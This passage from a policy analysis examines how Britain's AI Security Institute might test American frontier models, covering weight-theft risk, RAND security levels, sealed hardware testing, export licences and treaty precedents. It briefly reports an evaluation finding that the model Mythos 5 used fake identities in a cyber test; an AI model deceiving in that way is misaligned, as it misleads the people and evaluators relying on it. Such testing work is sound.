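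The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has much less power over unreleased models. AISI gets more access to those models through agreements with developers.

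The US government opposed European technology regulation well before this power took effect. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for the EU's digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. These complaints were about European regulation in general, and it is unclear how the US would respond to a formal request under Article 92, particularly one for source code.

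The American response to the British clause of October 2026 is also unclear. At the start of December, after the autumn's disputes, 10 Downing Street confirmed that the government would still pass the Bill. If the US objects, Britain could point out that the EU already has a power to test American models. But the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million, so companies have more reason to obey EU rules to stay in the EU market than to obey British rules to stay in Britain's.

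Working with the EU could make Britain harder to isolate. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Peter Kyle, the business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the one with the US. If they agreed on one set of tests, a developer could satisfy both with similar work, and the US would find it harder to present the tests as a British attack on American companies. But Britain might also be drawn into the EU's existing disputes with the US.

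### What Britain could offer or withhold

AISI's expertise is Britain's most useful contribution, because developers can use its findings to repair weaknesses before criminals discover them, and American agencies can compare its results with their own. Burnham's government is expanding this work. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

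That expertise is harder to use as a threat, because if Britain withheld details of a serious vulnerability to punish a developer or the White House, the model could still harm people in Britain. AISI can more credibly offer better tests in return for earlier access. The US government may find this offer less attractive if it trusts its own intelligence agencies to do the testing, or if it mainly wants to keep foreign governments away from new models.

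Britain could also restrict sales by a developer that refused to comply. The developer would lose revenue, but British customers, including people trying to defend their computers, would lose the model. Smith gives the example of a security flaw that someone found with OpenAI's tools in October 2026. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A ban on the best models could leave British companies worse at finding such flaws while foreign attackers kept using the models. A large fine would put pressure on the developer without immediately depriving customers of the model.

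Intelligence cooperation, though important to both countries, did not protect AISI's access in September 2026. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a new partnership that month between their defence departments on AI and autonomous systems, including work on protecting critical infrastructure. Within days, the White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public. The US was evidently able to strengthen defence cooperation while restricting AISI's access to models.

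Britain can also be selective about the intelligence it shares. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. Withholding intelligence to gain access to a model would be much riskier, because Britain relies heavily on American intelligence and a dispute over one AI company could damage work against terrorists or hostile states. Ministers can more safely use the intelligence relationship to reach sceptical American officials and show that AISI can protect secrets.

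Burnham also hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, including a principle that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, sees a chance for Britain to act as a go-between, as Harold Macmillan did for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in the same article, thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres.

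The presidency lets Britain set the agenda, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind members. The US boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If he endorsed independent testing at the Manchester summit, his officials would find it politically harder to oppose AISI's tests, though they could still refuse to give it the weights. Serving a contested notice on an American developer shortly before the summit would make his endorsement less likely, so ministers may have to choose between using a new power in 2027 and seeking American support for the compact.

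## Whether British custody of weights endangers US security, and how to test without it

A British copy of an American model's weights would increase the risk of theft by an amount that depends on how well Britain guards the copy and how well the developer guards the original. American officials have not published a full case against British custody, but the January 2025 rule, the June order and officials' remarks in September suggest four objections. Each extra copy gives thieves another target. Britain might protect its copy less well than the developer protects the original. The British state could use the model for hacking, or learn of flaws in American systems before the US fixed them. And a concession to Britain would encourage other allies to ask for the same.

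### Another copy to steal

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model's weights to a hostile state in a given year, and AISI would have a 5% chance of losing its copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, so the British copy would add 4.5 percentage points. The 10% and 5% figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but any copy that could be stolen adds some risk.

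Security researchers therefore advise developers to keep few copies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommended gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours a few physical sites, though mainly so that countries could monitor each other's use of AI.

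Britain can point out that a popular model already runs in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies, and that each needs a copy of the weights. One guarded copy in Britain might add little to the risk of theft. But a developer can monitor its own sites and set terms for its cloud suppliers. It could not monitor a British government building in the same way, and might never learn of a theft there.

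The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could download for free. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. The institutes gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so on about 20 tasks. In a separate test, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A hostile state that stole a leading closed model that month would have gained abilities it could not get from a free one, although the gap was narrowing.

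As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

### Who would guard the weights better

The RAND report gave governments and companies a common scale for this comparison. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. It also identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

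| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of those attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
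| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

American developers were well short of SL5, the top security level, in 2025. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have reached parts of SL4. She co-led a task force on SL5 and knew the companies, but outsiders could not check her personal estimate. Anthropic's policy that year, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promised protection against criminals, most insiders and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not against states that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company has since rewritten the policy. Researchers did not publish the first version of the detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* until 2026.

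According to Butcher, the most recent public judgement came in October 2026, when Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving knew the industry well, having worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before AISI, but he gave no evidence that the public can examine.

If Irving is right, a British copy would add less risk. If the developer's chance of losing the weights were 50% instead of 10%, AISI's 5% risk would raise the total by only 2.5 points, to 52.5%. But his statement does not show that Britain would do any better. If some of the world's richest companies cannot stop a hostile state from stealing weights, an institute with £66 million a year would also find it very hard.

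AISI does not appear to have published a security rating for its own systems. Its job advertisements have required basic vetting for all staff and higher clearance for some posts. There is no public report that it has leaked an unreleased model, but it has mostly used models on other people's servers, so this is weak evidence of how well it would guard a copy.

American officials could also point to weaknesses elsewhere in the British government. In October Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that hackers would breach the country's cyber defences (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). The next month an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. But that department runs a huge network for millions of claimants, and a single room holding one set of files is much easier to defend.

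Britain also has advantages that a private company lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments have classified intelligence about hostile hackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says companies may need help from their own countries' intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Britain has kept American nuclear weapons secrets for decades.

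A copy in a purpose-built facility run by British intelligence could therefore be safer than the developer's own copies, while one on AISI's ordinary research computers would probably be less safe. The purpose-built facility would slow research, because SL5 can mean cutting computers off from all outside networks. Thiergart thought it was an open question whether anyone could run a model for users at that level.

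### What the British state could do with a model

A government with its own copy could use the model without the developer knowing. AISI recruits partly from the British intelligence agencies and works with them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, revealed in 2018 how it decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret for its own operations. The US government has a similar process, so its officials know how tempting it is to keep a useful flaw secret and cannot assume that Britain would report every flaw it found with the model.

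Britain can answer that it already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with the US and has little reason to attack American systems. In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview, and Washington did not publicly object. The developers also trust foreigners with their technology. According to Thiergart, an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens. But unlike AISI, which answers to British ministers, those employees answer to an American company.

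Keeping the weights in California would largely prevent hidden use, because the developer could log what the testers did. But Britain could still learn of a flaw first, because an AISI tester could find a weakness in software that American agencies use by asking the model to look for one. The US could address this by testing earlier, or by requiring AISI to report every flaw immediately. Britain would lose little by reporting them, since its own departments use much of the same software and need the same repairs.

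### Demands from other allies

The Indian Express lists seven other countries with institutes like AISI: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The US would never agree to China having a copy of the weights. But if Britain and the other six each held one, and each copy had a 5% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one being stolen in a given year would be about 30%. A risk that seems tolerable for one ally would be much harder to accept for seven.

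The US has nevertheless given Britain privileges before without extending them to everyone. Only Australia and Britain have the defence export exemption created under the AUKUS partnership, and Britain's nuclear agreement with the US is exceptionally broad. The US could grant AISI access on conditions that few other countries would meet. A British law demanding the weights would set a worse precedent, because any country with a large enough market could pass the same law without asking the US.

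### The British case for access

Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who founded AISI, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" in a New York Times interview carried by The Indian Express. AISI has no product to sell and can report awkward results. Its July findings included Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Britain could leave such checks to CAISI's successor, CAISSI, but CAISSI receives only about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV.

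Early access also helps Britain protect its own systems. A minister told peers that after AISI tested Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators (debate reproduced by Westminster Brief). The centre reported in March that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the figures, say a full attempt costs about £65. Burnham said in November that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six combined (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

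Ministers also worry about relying on access that another government can withdraw. Narayan argued in October that if the state cannot control the technologies Britain relies on, its voters cannot control them either (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Woodward and Rogoyski compare Britain's position with Europe's former dependence on the American satellite navigation system GPS. The US never cut its allies off, but it could have, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

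AISI can do most of this without holding the weights, and a copy soon goes out of date, so Britain should put secure, timely testing ahead of obtaining the weights.

### Testing at the developer's American site

AISI could send staff to work at the developer's premises. The company would not have to make another copy of the weights, and it could watch for misuse. Other allies could have the same access without the company sending copies abroad. British testers might still learn of flaws in American systems before US agencies did, unless those agencies had already finished their own tests.

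AISI's visitors could run any test that needs deep access, if the developer let them. But the developer would own the computers, so AISI would have to trust its promise not to record the questions AISI asked, which might not be enough for the most secret tests.

There is also a risk that staff could steal a developer's ideas by remembering them. RAND explains in a later report on the techniques behind AI progress that companies can lock up weights in one place, but not ideas, which are spread across documents, messages and people's heads. Staff who spent a month with a developer's engineers would probably learn some of these ideas. The company could limit the risk by keeping staff away from its training methods, which most tests don't require.

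Under the published rules, AISI would need no US licence for this work, since the weights would stay in the United States. A new control on weights could require one if the visitors saw the weights themselves, and an order like the one in June would block the visits. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024. A permanent team there would save travel, but its members would still be foreign persons unless AISI hired Americans or permanent residents.

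### A sealed environment

A sealed environment would let AISI keep its questions secret without receiving the weights. It depends on chips that encrypt the data they are working on. The developer and AISI first inspect the testing software and agree on an exact version. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. If both sides find that the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the agreed version, the developer sends the key to decrypt the weights and AISI sends the key to decrypt its questions. The chip decrypts both inside its protected memory, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

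The results themselves could carry stolen data, so the two sides would also have to limit the size of each result. If each test could release only one kilobyte, smuggling out 2.1 terabytes of weights would take at least 2.1 billion tests.

AISI has tried this on a very small scale. In a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the partners ran GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, on protected hardware. They used public biology questions in place of a secret test. The trial showed that the method could work, but a trillion-weight model would be hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion weights. The larger model would need dozens of chips, and the hardware would have to protect data travelling between them. AISI does not seem to have published results from a trial with a leading model.

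The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, American researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. They could also make Nvidia's protected chips appear trustworthy when they were not. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the two governments would have to agree on who guarded it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes new hardware designed specifically for model weights, partly because existing protected chips are not secure enough for the most sensitive national security work.

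If the machine were in the United States, the weights would not leave the country, and AISI would need no licence to receive ordinary test scores. But AISI would have to rely on American guards to keep its questions secret. If the machine were in Britain, the developer would have to rely on British guards to protect the weights, and would first have to settle the export question with BIS. Keeping the machine in America with British and American seals on its case seems the better compromise. This would reduce the risk of theft and prevent most hidden use, but Britain could still learn of flaws from the results before US agencies had repaired them.

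### A licence exception for AISI

If BIS restored its control on weights, it could exempt AISI by name. AISI could then receive a copy and run any test the exemption's conditions allowed, without an individual licence. BIS could start from the exception in the January 2025 rule, but that exception's strict limits on data connections would have made a copy awkward to use.

BIS could require an agreed security level, regular inspections, a list of approved staff and a ban on passing the weights to anyone else. These conditions would address the fear that Britain would guard its copy badly. Limiting the exception to AISI, rather than extending it to every organisation in friendly countries, would also make it easier to refuse others. But another copy would still exist, and British officials could misuse it where the developer could not see them.

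The exception would need to cover letters to individual companies as well as published rules. Otherwise BIS could leave it in place and still stop a transfer by writing to the developer. It should also cover remote testing, in case Commerce again treated it as an export. AISI would gain day-to-day legal certainty, but a later administration could remove the exception as quickly as BIS had created it.

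### American tests first, then a guaranteed British period

Britain could accept that US agencies test first if they had to finish by a fixed date. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September. US agencies would have until 30 September to test it, matching the 30 days in Trump's executive order. AISI would then have three weeks, and the developer could release the model on 22 October. If AISI instead started on 16 September, halfway through the US period, the developer could release it on 7 October.

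This is the only arrangement that directly addresses the American fear that a foreign government will learn about flaws first. It gives the US time to start repairing its systems, but perhaps not to finish. The Tribune reports that a central monitoring service in Britain has cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The American period would easily cover repairs made at the new speed, but not at the old one.

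AISI could use the developer's servers to run any test the developer supported. Three weeks is long enough for many attacks on safeguards, but might be too short for retraining or a search for hidden behaviour. The schedule would not need a US licence, but the US government would have to promise not to block access by letter during the British testing period.

The guarantee would need an automatic start date, so that AISI could begin even if US agencies were late. It should also give AISI access no later than the first private partner gets it. Otherwise the US could let dozens of American companies use a model while AISI waited, as happened with Mythos 5.1. Developers would dislike delaying their launches, since they could lose sales while rivals caught up. Letting the two periods overlap would reduce those losses.

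### Agreements that removed a legal barrier

A formal agreement between governments would be harder to withdraw than a minister's understanding with the White House, and Britain has three precedents for one. In each case, Congress first changed or loosened an American law that had blocked cooperation, and Britain then accepted conditions in return.

The US-UK Data Access Agreement, signed in 2019, covers messages and other data held by technology companies. American law had generally barred these companies from giving the contents of messages directly to a foreign government, so British police had to ask the US Justice Department for help, which could take many months. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to remove this restriction for countries with suitable legal protections, and since October 2022 British authorities have been able to send orders straight to the companies.

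In return, besides accepting the ban on targeting people in the United States, Britain committed to using the agreement only for serious crime, removing its own barriers to American requests, and getting US permission before using some data in cases that raise free speech concerns. A company's duty to comply comes from British law rather than from the agreement, which removes the American legal barrier to compliance. An agreement on AI testing could work the same way.

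The AUKUS exemption covers weapons and military technology. The US used to require State Department approval for many defence exports to Britain and Australia, often for small parts or routine information. Congress told the department to consider an exemption, and in August 2024 the department judged that both countries had export controls comparable to America's. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries can exchange most military items without individual licences. Britain and Australia had to offer similar freedom to American exporters, and Australia created criminal offences for unauthorised transfers. The exemption excludes the most sensitive technologies.

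The State Department's exemption would not cover ordinary model weights, which fall under the Commerce Department. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a similar change in April 2024, dropping most of its list-based licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia. It kept its controls on dangerous end uses, including its power to impose licence requirements by letter. An AI agreement based on AUKUS could therefore leave these controls, the most likely source of conflict, in place, and the newest models might easily end up on the list of excluded technologies.

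The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement went much further. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons information, even with Britain. Talks on restoring cooperation were badly set back in 1950 by the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British wartime team who had spied for the Soviet Union. In 1958 Congress allowed the US to share weapons designs with an ally that had made substantial progress of its own. Britain qualified because it had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before.

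Under the agreement, Britain must protect American information to agreed standards and cannot pass it to another country without consent. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain also traded the US about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. Britain has no comparable AI model of its own to trade, although AISI's testing skills would be of some use to an American institute with a much smaller budget.

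The Data Access Agreement is the closest precedent for AI testing, because it deals with British orders that US law forbids an American company to obey. A similar agreement could allow remote testing by default and British custody of weights only in named facilities. The US would probably want security inspections, immediate reports of flaws and a ban on sharing with other countries. It might also ask Britain to limit its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted such limits as part of an AI partnership.

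Such an agreement could answer all four American objections if it limited the number of copies, restricted their use, set security standards and made other allies meet the same conditions. It could also replace individual licences. But the President could not guarantee that it would last without Congress, because a later administration could use the existing export statute against the developer. Congress would have to limit that power, much as it changed the law for nuclear information and data. Even then the US could withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and Britain would have some warning.

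### Drafting choices in a British statute

Parliament could prevent much of the conflict by giving AISI the power to test models but not to take copies of their weights. This version of the law would be the easiest to defend in Washington. For serious incidents, the law could add a power to order the developer to preserve the model.

If ministers insist on a power to take custody of weights, the statute could make it a last resort. AISI would have to explain to a judge which test it needed, why remote access or a sealed environment would not do, and how it would protect and eventually delete the copy. If the law allowed custody whenever remote testing was unavailable, an American ban on remote testing would lead to a demand for the weights just when the US was least likely to permit it. The judge should therefore be able to order custody only when there is a technical need for it, and not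 because a foreign government has blocked a less intrusive test.

The statute could also stop the clock while a developer waited for a US licence, so that a slow decision by BIS would not put the developer in breach of British law. For example, if the developer given 28 days by the notice served on 1 March 2027 applied for a licence on 3 March, it would have 26 days left when the clock stopped. If BIS granted the licence on 1 June, the last day of its 90-day period, the developer would then have until 27 June to hand over the weights.

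A developer could abuse this rule by submitting a poor application and failing to pursue it. To qualify for the suspension, it should have to apply within a week, show AISI its correspondence with BIS, preserve the model and offer any testing that US law still allowed. The suspension should also have a time limit, perhaps 120 days. After that, AISI could demand remote access instead of the weights, rather than fine the company for complying with US law.

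Even a fair suspension could let the developer release the model before AISI had tested it. Parliament could bar a British launch until the tests were finished, but British customers would go without the model until then. A narrower rule could delay only the riskiest uses, such as unrestricted hacking tools. That would keep some pressure on the developer without cutting off ordinary customers.

The law should treat a formal American prohibition differently from a request. A developer could claim the suspension only if it produced a published rule or a signed order, which AISI could read in confidence. A phone call from the White House would not count, though the US government might respond by issuing formal orders more often.

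The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019 lets British judges order companies abroad to produce electronic data, but only where a suitable international agreement exists. It became law eight months before Britain and the US signed the Data Access Agreement. An AI statute could similarly create a power to demand weights held abroad but bar its use until Britain had an agreement with the developer's home country. AISI could use its remote-testing powers immediately, and ministers could show Washington a finished law when negotiating over custody.
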